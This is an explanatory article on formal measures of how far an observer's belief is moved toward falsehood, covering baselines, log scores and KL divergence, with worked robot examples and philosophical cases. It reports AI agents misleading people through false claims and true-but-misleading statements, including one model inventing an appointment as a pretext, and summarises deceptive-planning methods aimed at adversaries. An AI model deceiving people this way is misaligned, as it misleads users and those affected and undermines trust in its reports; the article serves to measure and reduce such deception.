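# Measures of how far an observer's belief has moved toward falsehood

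## The observer, the true state and five test beliefs

A measure of induced false belief quantifies how far one agent's behavior has moved the beliefs of another agent, the observer, away from the truth. Some authors call the observer the "receiver" or "listener". Philosophers of signalling, economists who study communication and computer scientists who build planners and dialogue systems have all proposed such measures. Four candidates are the drop in the probability the observer gives to the true state, the probability it places on false propositions, the shift in its log-odds against the truth, and the KL divergence from the belief that an honest policy would have produced.

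A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting their results. Once its predictions include what people will believe, it needs a measure of how far those beliefs move toward falsehood. Language models can already plan in this way. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether they could choose actions, rather than words, that bring about a given belief in someone else. Only GPT-5 outperformed the human participants, and the models tended to do better when the change of belief was not deceptive. The instruction "do not mislead" does not rank a planner's options. To follow it, the planner must work out which of two routes, or two true sentences, would leave the observer further from the truth, and by how much.

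### Why a count of false statements will not do

The obvious measure is how often a speaker says something false. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) define one such measure as the share of a speaker's utterances that a judging language model marks as false. This is easy to compute because it needs only the transcript and the facts, but it leaves out the observer. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) defines lying by the accepted meaning of the words and what the speaker believes, whereas defining deception requires a model of how the audience interprets the message.

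True statements can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", a true present-tense statement meant to make people believe there had never been one. Philosophers call such a statement a palter.

AI agents can palter, or mislead with true statements, more often than they lie. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) put agents into a simulated company workspace to divide up tasks for their employees. Two of the employees had privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, and the other agents kept pressing for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled using only true statements, so counting falsehoods would have missed 66 of the 107 agents that misled. In a variant, an agent could accept a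 movable four o'clock appointment and then cite it as the reason for missing the colleague's meeting. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in eight of ten runs. Instructing agents to "never lie on Alice's behalf" did not help much. Of 100 agents given this instruction, 30 still made false claims, compared with 28 without it.

A technically false statement can also bring a listener's belief closer to the truth if that belief was wrong enough to begin with, as Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*. If a train leaves at 3:10, someone who thinks it leaves at noon is better off being told "three o'clock". Other false statements leave the listener's belief unchanged. Sobel's example is puffery, the inflated claims found in sales pitches and letters of recommendation, which an experienced reader discounts in full.

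Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception by language models. All 50 test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis.

*Truth and Deception* (2026) gives a more formal reason to look beyond the words. In its game-theoretic model, a sender pays one penalty for lying and another for the gap between the receiver's belief and the sender's own expectation of the state. The second penalty makes sense if the sender knows the state and cares about the gap, or if an enforcer eventually learns something about the state. It doesn't help an enforcer who sees only the reports and the language used, because the sender can always find a way of reporting that shifts beliefs while leaving those records looking the same. A planner that scores its own plans can apply the second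 penalty to itself because it knows the state.

### The observer and one update

The model has a finite set of possible states, exactly one of them actual. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each state. The agent sees the true state and acts, and the act may be a message or a movement. The observer then updates by Bayes' rule, using its own model of the agent's policy, that is, of how likely the agent is to perform each act in each state:

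P(s | a) = π(a | s) P(s) / Σ π(a | s′) P(s′)

Here P(s) is the prior probability of state s, π(a | s) is the probability the observer assigns to act a in state s, and the sum runs over all states s′. The result, P(s | a), is the posterior.

Suppose a robot is carrying a part to one of three workbenches, A, B or C. A worker is watching and has no idea which one it is going to, so the worker's prior is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The robot turns left. The worker expects a left turn 60% of the time when the robot is going to A, and 20% of the time when it is going to B or to C. Multiplying each of these probabilities by 1/3 gives 0.2, 0.067 and 0.067, which add up to 1/3. Dividing each result by that sum gives a posterior of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). When the prior is even, the posterior is the probabilities the observer gives the action for each destination, rescaled to add up to one, so only their ratios matter.

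By the same arithmetic, a false announcement can move the worker's belief toward the truth. In this example, the worker starts out nearly sure of C, at (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), while the robot is in fact going to A. The robot announces "B". The worker thinks the robot would say this 60% of the time if bound for B, 30% if bound for A, since it often confuses those two benches, and 1% if bound for C. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these likelihoods gives 0.015, 0.03 and 0.009 for A, B and C, so the probability of A rises from 0.05 to 0.015/0.054, or about 0.28.

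An observer can also have an accurate model of the policy and still end up further from the truth. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, describe a sender that uses a signal with probability 7/9 in one state, 2/9 in a second and never in a third. A receiver who knows this and assigns each state a prior probability of 1/3 updates to (7/9, 2/9, 0) after getting the signal. If the second state is the true one, the receiver's probability for it has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9, even though the receiver made no mistake in reasoning.

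The planner cannot observe the observer's beliefs directly, so it computes every posterior from its own model of the observer, which consists of a guess at the prior and a guess at what the observer expects of the planner. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) calls this a second-order theory of mind, meaning the planner's estimate of how the observer interprets the planner. For dialogue, the 2025 paper by Abdulhai and colleagues assumes a naive listener who takes each stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. Any of these guesses may be wrong, and an error in them directly affects the score.

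### Probability, log-odds, log score and KL divergence

All four measures use a few standard quantities. The calculations below take A as the true state and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) as the belief. Logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats.

The probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which it is true. "The part is not going to A" has probability P(B) + P(C) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

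The log-odds of state A against state B are ln[P(A)/P(B)], here ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.10. They are zero when the two states are equally likely and negative when B is more likely. When the observer sees an act, it divides the probability it gave that act in state A by the probability it gave it in state B, then adds the logarithm of the result to the prior log-odds. For the left turn, this gives 0 + ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.10.

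The log score measures a belief's accuracy using only the probability assigned to the true state, A. It equals −ln P(A), so a belief with P(A) = 0.6 scores −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, while the prior scores −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10. Lower scores mean greater accuracy, and the score grows without limit as P(A) approaches zero.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares one belief with another. It is the expected log ratio between two distributions, with the expectation taken under the first:

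D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) ln[P(s)/Q(s)]

The KL divergence from the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to the even prior is 0.6 ln 1.8 + 0.4 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.15 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.14 nats, so their order matters. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are equal, and it is infinite if the second rules out a state that the first allows. As Fallis and Lewis note, if the first distribution is certainty about the true state, the KL divergence is the log score of the second.

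### Five beliefs to score

A small example is enough to show how the measures differ. There are three states, A, B and C, of which A is true, and the observer's prior gives them equal probability. A truthful policy, the rule of behaviour that serves as the honest standard, would have brought the observer to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the honest posterior. This posterior falls short of certainty because honest behaviour often gives only partial evidence, as when a robot takes its ordinary route and only partly reveals where it is going. The agent might instead have induced any of five other posteriors.

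| Belief | A (true) | B | C | First intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Honest posterior | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Plain lie | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | misleading |
| Spread doubt | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | misleading, but as badly? |
| Silence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | unsure |
| Elimination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | unsure |
| More than honest | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | not misleading |

In the easy case, a plain lie, the robot announces bench B to a trusting worker, who ends up 80% sure of the wrong bench.

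Like the plain lie, spread doubt leaves the true state, A, at 0.1, but it divides the rest evenly among the false states. The observer is 90% sure that the answer is not A, but considers no single false answer more likely than not. Fallis and Lewis report that formal epistemologists disagree about whether the distribution of probability among the false states affects accuracy. Those who think it does prefer the even spread. Philosophers similarly disagree about what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls negative deception, in which a person loses a true belief, or never gets it, without acquiring a false one. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted this as deception. Others reply that ignorance is different from error.

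In the table, "silence" means an act that the observer considers equally likely in every state, so it leaves the observer's belief unchanged. Actual silence is often informative, and Sobel notes that beliefs after it generally differ from the prior. Silence in the table's sense leaves the observer no worse off than before, but much worse off than honest conduct would. Fallis and Lewis would call this keeping someone in the dark rather than deception. Sobel's definition counts it as deception whenever another message would have left the observer closer to the truth. They disagree about the baseline, which is the belief one compares with the induced posterior.

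Elimination has the form of a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. Your belief goes from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The probabilities of the right cup and the remaining wrong cup have risen in the same ratio, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that you have learned something and nobody has misled you. Their argument is convincing for the cups but harder to accept for fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Once males have adjusted to the mimicry, the signal rules out only the possibility that no female of either kind is near, and the ratio between the probabilities of a mate and a predator stays the same. Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal is then neither misleading nor deceptive, though they grant that it seems deceptive.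 The test example gives a further reason to doubt their argument, because honest conduct would have put A at 0.6 and B at only 0.2.

The "more than honest" belief is that of a worker who has seen the robot swing so wide towards A that no other destination makes sense. This belief is closer to the truth than honest conduct would have made it, so anyone who cares only about accuracy has no complaint. A stricter critic might still object that the worker is surer than the ordinary evidence would warrant.

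### Misleading, intending and gaining

Everyday talk of deception does not distinguish between whether an act misled the observer, whether the agent intended that, and whether the agent gained by it. All four measures take beliefs and the true state as inputs, so they can show only whether the act misled the observer.

Philosophers traditionally define deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief. Many therefore use "mislead" more broadly, for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Here too, an agent misleads the observer if it leaves the observer further from the truth than the baseline, whether or not it meant to.

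Intent is hard to infer from behaviour. Shi and colleagues imagine a language model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model might say this because it lacks the facts, because training rewarded it for agreeing with users, or because it has an objective that the user's false belief would serve. Even a record of the agent's reasoning may not reveal its intent. Of the 41 agents that made false claims in the experiment by Taraz and colleagues, 20 had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those 20 then argued the doubt away. The researchers left intent out of their definition of deception.

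Biologists drop intent for a different reason: animals such as fireflies have little or no intent. Many biologists, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, ask whether the sender benefits from misleading, because a benefit explains why the misleading signal is no accident. But whether the sender benefits depends on what its payoff is compared with. Fallis and Lewis construct a game with two equally likely states in which a misleading signal earns the sender 4. The sender would have earned 0 if the receiver had known the truth, so it seems to have gained by misleading. It would have earned 12 with an uninformative signal, so it also seems to have lost. The receiver's probability for the true state drops from 1/2 to 1/3 whichever comparison is used.

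## Compared with what: the prior, an honest message or the best available message

Whether an act misleads, like whether it benefits the agent, depends on a comparison. Three of the four measures score the induced posterior and a baseline belief, then take the difference. The fourth, KL divergence, uses the baseline as one of the two beliefs it compares. All four require someone to choose the baseline, which could be the observer's prior, the belief an honest message would have produced, or the belief the most informative message available to the agent would have produced.

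The table applies each of these to the worker and the three workbenches. The entries are changes in the worker's probability of A, the true state. The last column assumes that the robot could have swung wide towards A, which would have brought that probability to 0.9.

| Belief | P(A) | Against the prior (1/3) | Against the honest posterior (0.6) | Against the best available (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
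| Plain lie, spread doubt | 0.1 | −0.23 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Silence | 0.33 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.57 |
| Elimination | 0.5 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Honest posterior | 0.6 | +0.27 | 0 | −0.30 |
| More than honest | 0.9 | +0.57 | +0.30 | 0 |

Only the plain lie and spread doubt show a loss in every column. Silence and elimination show a loss against the honest posterior but not against the prior. Even the honest posterior shows a loss in the last column, because the robot took its ordinary route when a clearer one was available.

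### Sobel's case against the prior

In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) says that beliefs are bad only in comparison with other beliefs the receiver could have had. He explains in an earlier paper why a comparison is needed. If deceiving meant making the receiver assign the truth zero probability, almost nothing would qualify, since only a very naive receiver or one with a faulty model would do so. If it meant leaving the receiver less than certain of the truth, almost everything would qualify. Sobel therefore asks whether another message would have left the receiver closer to the truth. His main definition measures closeness by the ratios between the true state's probability and those of the false states. The prior matters only if some available message, such as an uninformative silence, would leave the receiver's beliefs unchanged.

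Sobel finds two faults in using the prior as the baseline. Suppose the worker distrusts the robot so much that any announcement lowers the probability of A from 1/3 to 0.2. Measured against the prior, every announcement is deceptive, even though the worker ends up with the same belief whichever one the robot picks. If the worker finds silence just as suspicious, the robot cannot avoid deceiving. Sobel thinks a definition of deception must rule out both results. Under his definition, a sender with a finite list of messages always has one that is not deceptive, and nobody can deceive a receiver who draws the same conclusion from every message.

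As Sobel concedes, a sender can be left without a harmless message only if the receiver's expectations are wrong. When a receiver knows the sender's policy and updates by Bayes' rule, the probability of the true state, averaged over the messages the sender would send in that state, never falls below the prior, so at least one of those messages must be harmless. But a planner can't assume that observers have an accurate model of it.

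A drawback of Sobel's choice is that it counts partial disclosure as deceptive whenever full disclosure was possible. A seller who truthfully reports one of two defects counts as a deceiver, even though the report improved the buyer's beliefs. So does a highly able job applicant who doesn't pay for the credential that would have proved their ability. An agent that keeps a confidence also counts as a deceiver. In the workspace experiment by Taraz and colleagues, this would have included an agent that merely declined to say why two employees were avoiding a colleague, because it could have explained why.

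The result also depends on which alternatives one allows. Sobel names the alternative message in each of several advertising cases. In one, Kellogg's claimed that children who ate its Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast, and cited a study in which half the children showed no increase. One alternative he lists is a complete description of the evidence. Another is an advertisement about some other feature of the cereal, which would presumably have left parents' beliefs about attentiveness unchanged, so using it as the comparison makes the prior the baseline again.

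Sobel does not think eliminating deception, in his sense, is always good for receivers. Large penalties can force senders to reveal everything, but if disclosure is costly, the penalties can also drive firms out of business and leave both sides worse off. Before the state is known, a receiver may even prefer an arrangement in which some messages will be deceptive over one in which messages carry no information.

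### Withholding and misleading

Fallis and Lewis measure the change in belief from the prior. In one of their games, females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and one signal amounts to "terrestrial or amphibious". An amphibious female who sends this signal withholds her exact type, but the signal rules out a false state, as the empty cup did in the shell game, so they do not count it as misleading. Sobel would call it deceptive if she could have sent a signal that meant "amphibious".

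Fallis and Lewis's argument works if the prior is the right baseline, but it doesn't show that the prior is the right one. In a 2015 paper, Fallis himself agreed with Chisholm and Feehan that keeping someone from becoming better informed counts as deception. He and Lewis also grant that withholding information sometimes misleads.

Ordinary usage seems to favour Fallis and Lewis here, since few people would say that a colleague who declines to answer a question is deceiving them. But a prior baseline is awkward in a longer exchange. Suppose the robot's lie lowers the worker's probability for A from 1/3 to 0.1, and a partial correction raises it to 0.25. The correction counts as an improvement of 0.15 if we measure from the belief just before it, even though the worker is still worse off than at the start. Measuring everything from the start gives the robot no credit for this. But the worker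 will also have learned things from other people in the meantime, so the starting belief becomes a poor guide to what the worker would have thought without the robot.

### The fireflies

The predatory fireflies are a difficult case for both views. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* works through the case with numbers and invented species. A male approaching a new patch of forest assigns probability 1/3 to a mate, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes him certain of a mate. When the first predator copies the flash, the probability he assigns to a predator drops from 1/6 to 0, and the signal is misleading on any of the three baselines.

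Then the males adapt. Mates and predators now flash alike, and a flash moves a male's probabilities to 2/3 for a mate, 1/3 for a predator and 0 for nothing. If the flash comes from a predator, his probability for the truth has doubled, so Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal no longer misleads. They recognize that a looser definition of "misleading" would avoid this conclusion, but it would also count a person who turns over an empty cup in the shell game as misled.

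Comparing messages doesn't settle whether the predator's flash is deceptive either, because the answer depends on which other signals she can send. If she can only copy the mating flash or stay dark, the flash is more accurate, because every mate and every predator flashes and darkness would convince the male that nobody is there. If she can also give a flash that males would recognise as a predator's, copying the mating flash is deceptive.

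Several commenters on the post argue that an adapted receiver can still be deceived. One describes a population in which nearly everyone tells the truth. Good people make up 49% of it and truthful evil people another 49%, while the remaining 2% are evil and lie. Someone asks a stranger whether they are good, and the stranger says yes. Only good people and liars say yes, so the probability that the stranger is good rises to 49/51, or about 96%. If the stranger is in fact a liar, the probability assigned to the exact truth has risen from 2% to about 4%, much as it did for the firefly, but the probability that the stranger is evil has fallen from 51% to about 4%. Another commenter objected that strategic evil people would all lie, which would make a yes uninformative. The answer was that some evil people may still be unwilling to lie.

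In a second counterexample, a seeker looks for an object that may lie north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses want to help and one third want to hinder, and everyone knows this. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be hostile. But south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so the seeker walks the wrong way. The commenter thinks the firefly case is similar because the male is right to raise his probability for a predator, but his probability for a mate also rises, from 1/3 to 2/3, which brings him within the predator's reach.

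Comparing the lie with an honest message reveals the harm in the seeker's case. Had the witness said "north", the probability of north would have risen to 2/3, twice what it was after the lie. In the stranger's case, the same comparison misses the harm if one scores exact states. Only truthful evil people answer "no", so that honest answer would have lowered the probability of "evil liar" from 2% to zero, making the lie more accurate. The harm appears only when one scores the question that was asked, whether the stranger is good or evil. Some of the disagreement about fireflies is therefore about which propositions to score, and changing the baseline will not resolve it.

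Fallis and Lewis have since changed their minds. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, gives a new account of a signal's content, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver. The forum post takes from Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett the related idea of defining a signal's meaning by the cases in which sender and receiver both want to communicate. The flash then means "mate", whatever it has come to indicate statistically, so a predator's flash is false.

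*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) does not compare probabilities. It classes the flash as deceptive because the flash's function is to produce the same state in the male's mind that a real mate would produce, but with false content. This account matches intuition about fireflies, but it gives a planner nothing to minimise because it concerns what a trait is for and does not measure how far a belief has moved.

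### Fair arrangements that still mislead

In *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. He treats sender and receiver as jointly operating a channel that turns states of the world into acts, and he applies rate-distortion analysis from information theory. The analysis finds the least information a channel must carry to keep the average error, or distortion, below a chosen level. An act's distortion is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff in the game, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the simplest game, with three equally likely states and one right act for each, the average distortion without communication is 2/3. Removing all distortion takes log₂ 3 bits (about 1.58).

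When their interests differ, the sender and the receiver each have their own distortion, and some pairs of distortion values cannot be reached no matter how much information passes between them. The best reachable pairs form a frontier, where one side can gain only if the other loses.

His example is the game with the three types of female. In each of the first two states, the receiver has an ideal act, worth 10 to the receiver but only 2 to the sender. In both of these states, a compromise act is worth 8 to the receiver and 10 to the sender. In the third state, their interests agree. Halfway along the frontier, the sender prompts the compromise act 70% of the time in the first state and 30% of the time in the second. After the signal that does this, the receiver assigns the three states probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0).

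If the second state is the true one, the probability of the truth falls from 1/3 to 0.3, and the sender gets 10 instead of 2. Functional theories, which define deception by the sender's benefit from misleading, class this as deceptive. Skyrms's theory does so because he counts a signal as misleading if it makes the true state less probable or a false one more probable. The signal is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's stricter test, since the log score and two other standard measures of inaccuracy all get worse. Yet a team trying to be fair to both sides might have designed this arrangement.

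Martínez disputes Skyrms's talk of manipulation, though not his definition, and points out that the receiver can also put pressure on the sender by refusing to perform the compromise act. His argument is limited because the halfway arrangement is not an equilibrium, so something other than self-interest has to hold both parties to it. A fair division of payoffs also does not undo the drop from 1/3 to 0.3. But the example does show that a bad score for one signal need not mean a bad policy. If the agreed policy is the honest standard, the receiver's belief of (0.7, 0.3, 0) is the honest posterior, so there is no shortfall.

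Martínez's sender has a signal for every state, so the problem comes from conflicting interests. A shortage of signals can also cause it. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which senders would do best by revealing the exact state but have only two signals for three states. At first, terrestrial females send one signal, and amphibious and aquatic females share the other. An amphibious female then does better by sometimes sending the terrestrial signal, which gives her a payoff of 5 instead of 2. If she does so two times in seven, a male who receives the terrestrial signal from her assigns the truth a probability of only 2/9, down from his prior of 1/3. If all amphibious females come to send it every time, the signal means "terrestrial or amphibious" and is no longer misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard.

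If she had kept to the original grouping, he would have assigned probability 1/2 to the truth, so that is the sensible baseline for her. Comparing her with a signal that reveals her exact type would show a shortfall of 1/2 even when she follows the honest grouping, although no policy with two signals can identify all three types. The honest message has to be one the agent could have sent, and for a robot whose only signal is its route, that message may be vague. But being feasible is not enough to make a policy a good standard, because someone who is free to choose a vague one can excuse a lot of vagueness.

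One could try to take that choice away from the agent by looking at how others use the same signals. A reply to *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, a forum post about Martínez's paper, argues that deceivers stand out among senders whose signals reliably help anyone who takes them at face value. The philosopher Gregory McWhirter formally defines deception as profiting from a signal by using it differently from the rest of the population. Fallis and Lewis object that if the whole population adopts a misleading policy, receivers are still misled even though nobody departs from the norm. Common practice is some evidence of what an honest message would have conveyed, but it can't be the definition.

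### When the agent does not know the truth

So far the agent has known the true state, but often it has only evidence. Sobel suggests judging an uncertain sender's statements against what the sender observed, and when sender and receiver start from different beliefs, he applies his definitions from the sender's point of view. A sender may then try to deceive and fail, or deceive without trying. Some people seem to judge their own messages by the belief they expect to cause. In a laboratory game reported in *Deception Aversion* (Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo, 2025), many subjects lied to avoid deceiving.

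One of Sobel's examples can be applied to the workbenches. The robot has learned that the part goes to A or B, each equally likely, but tells a trusting worker "A or C". If the destination turns out to be A, the statement was true and the worker gave A a probability of 1/2, the same as after an honest "A or B", so scoring the message against the truth shows no harm. Scoring it against the robot's evidence does, because the message gives the actual destination a probability of 1/4 when averaged over A and B, while the honest message gives it 1/2.

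A lie can also look better than honesty by luck. Sobel imagines a weather forecaster who has evidence for a 95% chance of rain but reports 5%. If the day stays dry, listeners who believed the report had assigned a probability of 0.95 to the true outcome, while an honest report would have led them to assign it 0.05.

Comparing an uncertain agent's message with the best message in hindsight would be even worse, because it would penalise every honest expression of doubt. If a forecaster honestly says 95% and it rains, "it will certainly rain" would have counted as the better message. A planner that maximises the expected probability of the truth would exaggerate even without hindsight, since reporting 95% gives an expected value of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and claiming certainty gives 0.95. The log score prevents this, because it penalises false certainty infinitely and its expected value is best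 when the listener ends up with the forecaster's own probabilities.

The agent's own probabilities are the right target for the observer's belief only if the observer has no further evidence. Suppose a worker has seen a delivery list that a robot has not. Replacing the worker's belief with the robot's would discard what the worker learned from the list. For an uncertain agent, the most suitable baseline is the belief the observer would reach from its own prior after an honest and feasible report of the agent's evidence, including the agent's doubts. The agent can estimate this baseline before it acts, using its model of the observer. An auditor who later learns the true state can separately score the observer's belief against it, but would need a record of what the agent believed at the time to distinguish a misleading report from an honest one that turned out wrong.

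## The drop in probability given to the true state

Once there is a baseline, the simplest measure is how far the observer's probability for the true state has fallen below it. Let b be the probability that the baseline belief gives to the true state, and p the probability that the induced posterior gives it. The drop can take two forms:

plain difference = b − p

log ratio = ln(b/p)

Both measures are positive if the observer ends up further from the truth than the baseline, and negative if the observer ends up closer. The plain lie leaves the worker's probability for bench A at 0.1 instead of 0.6, so the plain difference is 0.5 and the log ratio is ln 6, or 1.79 nats.

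### The log ratio as lost accuracy

The log ratio is a change in log score, because ln(b/p) = (−ln p) − (−ln b). It is also a change in KL divergence. Certainty in the truth is the distribution that gives A probability 1 and gives B and C probability 0. The KL divergence from this distribution to a belief P is

D(certainty‖P) = 1 · ln[1/P(A)] + 0 + 0 = −ln P(A)

The formula weights each state by its probability under the first distribution. Here that distribution represents complete knowledge of the truth, so the false states have zero weight and only the log score of P remains. The log ratio is therefore how much the act has increased the divergence between complete knowledge of the truth and the observer's belief.

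Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, suggests using this divergence to measure a signal's accuracy. In his example, a signal leaves three states with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second is the true one. The signal is then −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit (0.69 nats) from the truth. He offers this as an alternative to Brian Skyrms's view that a signal's content consists of the changes it makes to the probabilities. Godfrey-Smith argues that a receiver who knows how the world probably is has no use for also knowing how the probabilities have changed.

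Skyrms counts any rise in a false state's probability as misleading, and Fallis and Lewis show that this test gives odd results over several steps. Suppose A is true and some evidence moves an observer's probabilities for A, B and C from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). By his test, the evidence is misleading because B has become more probable. If further evidence moves the observer straight back, that is misleading too, because C has become more probable. On the log ratio, the two steps score −0.18 and +0.18, which sum to zero. Drops in either form add up over any number of steps, so a planner can score a conversation one message at a time and get the same total as from comparing only the first and last beliefs.

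The table gives the log score of each test belief and its log ratio against two baselines, in nats. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Belief | P(A) | Log score | Drop from the honest posterior | Drop from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 1.20 |
| Spread doubt | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 1.20 |
| Silence | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Elimination | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.18 | −0.41 |
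| Honest posterior | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 | −0.59 |
| More than honest | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.41 | −0.99 |

The last two columns differ by 0.59 in every row, so changing the baseline moves the zero point without changing the order. A planner that picks the act with the lowest score will pick the same one whichever baseline it uses. The baseline matters if the planner has a threshold, such as "never score above zero".

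McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, explains the units with a guessing game. Someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024. Each answer that halves the list of candidates doubles the guesser's probability for the right number, which is a gain of one bit. The log score is the information an observer would still gain by learning the truth. The plain lie increases that amount by 1.79 nats, or 2.6 bits, so the worker would need between two and three such answers to make up for it.

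### Small probabilities and unlimited penalties

For a single act with a known result, the plain difference and the log ratio always give the same order, because both rise as p falls. They can disagree once a planner has to add scores together, for instance when it averages over uncertain results, affects several people at once or weighs deception against delivery time. Here are three falls of the same size:

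| Fall in the probability of the truth | Plain difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.001 | 0.019 | 3.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.581 | 0.019 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 to 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.02 |

The fall from 0.02 to 0.001 is tiny as a difference, but as a log ratio it is larger than the fall caused by the plain lie. The difference fits intuition better if the worker is about to choose a bench, since a worker who gives A one chance in 50 is no more likely to go there than one who gives it one chance in 1,000. The log ratio fits better if the worker will keep learning. Suppose the worker gets a series of independent clues, each three times as likely if the part is going to A as if it is not. The worker then needs four clues to think A more likely than not when starting from 0.02, and seven when starting from 0.001.

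Neither form works well near certainty. When the probability given to the true state falls from 0.999 to 0.98, both forms measure the drop as about 0.02, but the observer's chance of being wrong rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. That increase could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to skip a safety check.

The log ratio has the advantage of adding up across unrelated questions. Suppose a robot lowers a worker's probability for the truth from 0.6 to 0.1 on each of two such questions. The log ratio is 1.79 for each question and 3.58 for the two combined, whether one adds the scores or treats the pair as a single question. The plain difference is 0.5 for each question, but for the pair treated as a single question it is 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35, which is less than for either question alone. McCutcheon points out how much work additivity saves. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors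 can turn out in 2⁶³ ways, but a forecaster's log score for the whole tournament is just the sum of the scores for its 63 matches.

The drawback is that the log ratio, unlike the plain difference, has no upper limit. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes, this makes the log score a sensible choice for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. But a planner may have to make that distinction on very poor evidence.

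Suppose a robot picks whichever of two routes has the lower average log ratio. The crowded route always lowers the worker's probability for A from 0.6 to 0.5, a log ratio of 0.18. The quiet route leaves it at 0.6 in 99 cases out of 100 and lowers it to one in a million in the other. The quiet route's average is 0.13, so the robot takes it. If the probability in the bad case were one in a trillion, the average would be 0.27 and the robot would take the crowded route. If it were zero, the average would be infinite. Under the plain difference, the quiet route is better in all three cases, with an average of 0.006 against 0.1. The choice under the log ratio therefore depends on whether the worker's probability is one in a million or one in a trillion, and the worker's behavior would probably not reveal which.

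The economist Reinhard Selten made a similar complaint about the log score. McCutcheon replied that the penalty is only about 40 bits even for an outcome the forecaster gave one chance in a trillion, and that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens deserves an infinite penalty, because such a person would in theory accept and lose any number of bets. This is a fair answer for forecasters, who choose their own probabilities, but a planner has to guess someone else's. In the dialogue model of Abdulhai and colleagues, a trusting listener who hears a lie about a yes-or-no question still gives the truth a small probability ε. If the listener started at 1/2, the lie scores 3.9 nats when ε is 0.01 and 6.2 when ε is 0.001. The plain difference in probability barely changes, from 0.49 to 0.499.

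An infinite score can also leave a planner unable to choose. If every route has some chance of driving p to zero, every route has the same infinite average. A designer can avoid this by assuming that the observer gives every act at least a small positive probability in every state, but the size of that minimum then determines the worst penalties.

### Confusion and conviction

The measure depends only on the probability of the true state, so the plain lie and spread doubt both score 1.79, although one worker is convinced that the part is going to B and the other is just confused. This requires three or more states. With two, which Sobel calls the easy case, the false state gets whatever probability the true one loses.

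People who design deceptive systems distinguish between leaving an observer unsure and convincing the observer of something false. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who watches a system to work out its goals. Diversionary deception leads the adversary to any wrong conclusion, while targeted deception leads to a particular wrong conclusion that the designer has chosen. In equivocal deception, the adversary thinks the real goal and a chosen false one explain the behavior equally well.

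All three kinds of deception appear among the test beliefs. The plain lie is targeted deception, aimed at B. Spread doubt is diversionary, since B and C both look more likely than A and it does not matter to the deceiver which of them the worker picks. Elimination, at (0.5, 0.5, 0), is the belief an equivocal deceiver aims for. The true-state measure gives the targeted and diversionary beliefs the same score, but gives the equivocal one only 0.18 against the honest posterior. Against the prior, the equivocal belief scores −0.41, so the measure counts it as an improvement in the worker's beliefs.

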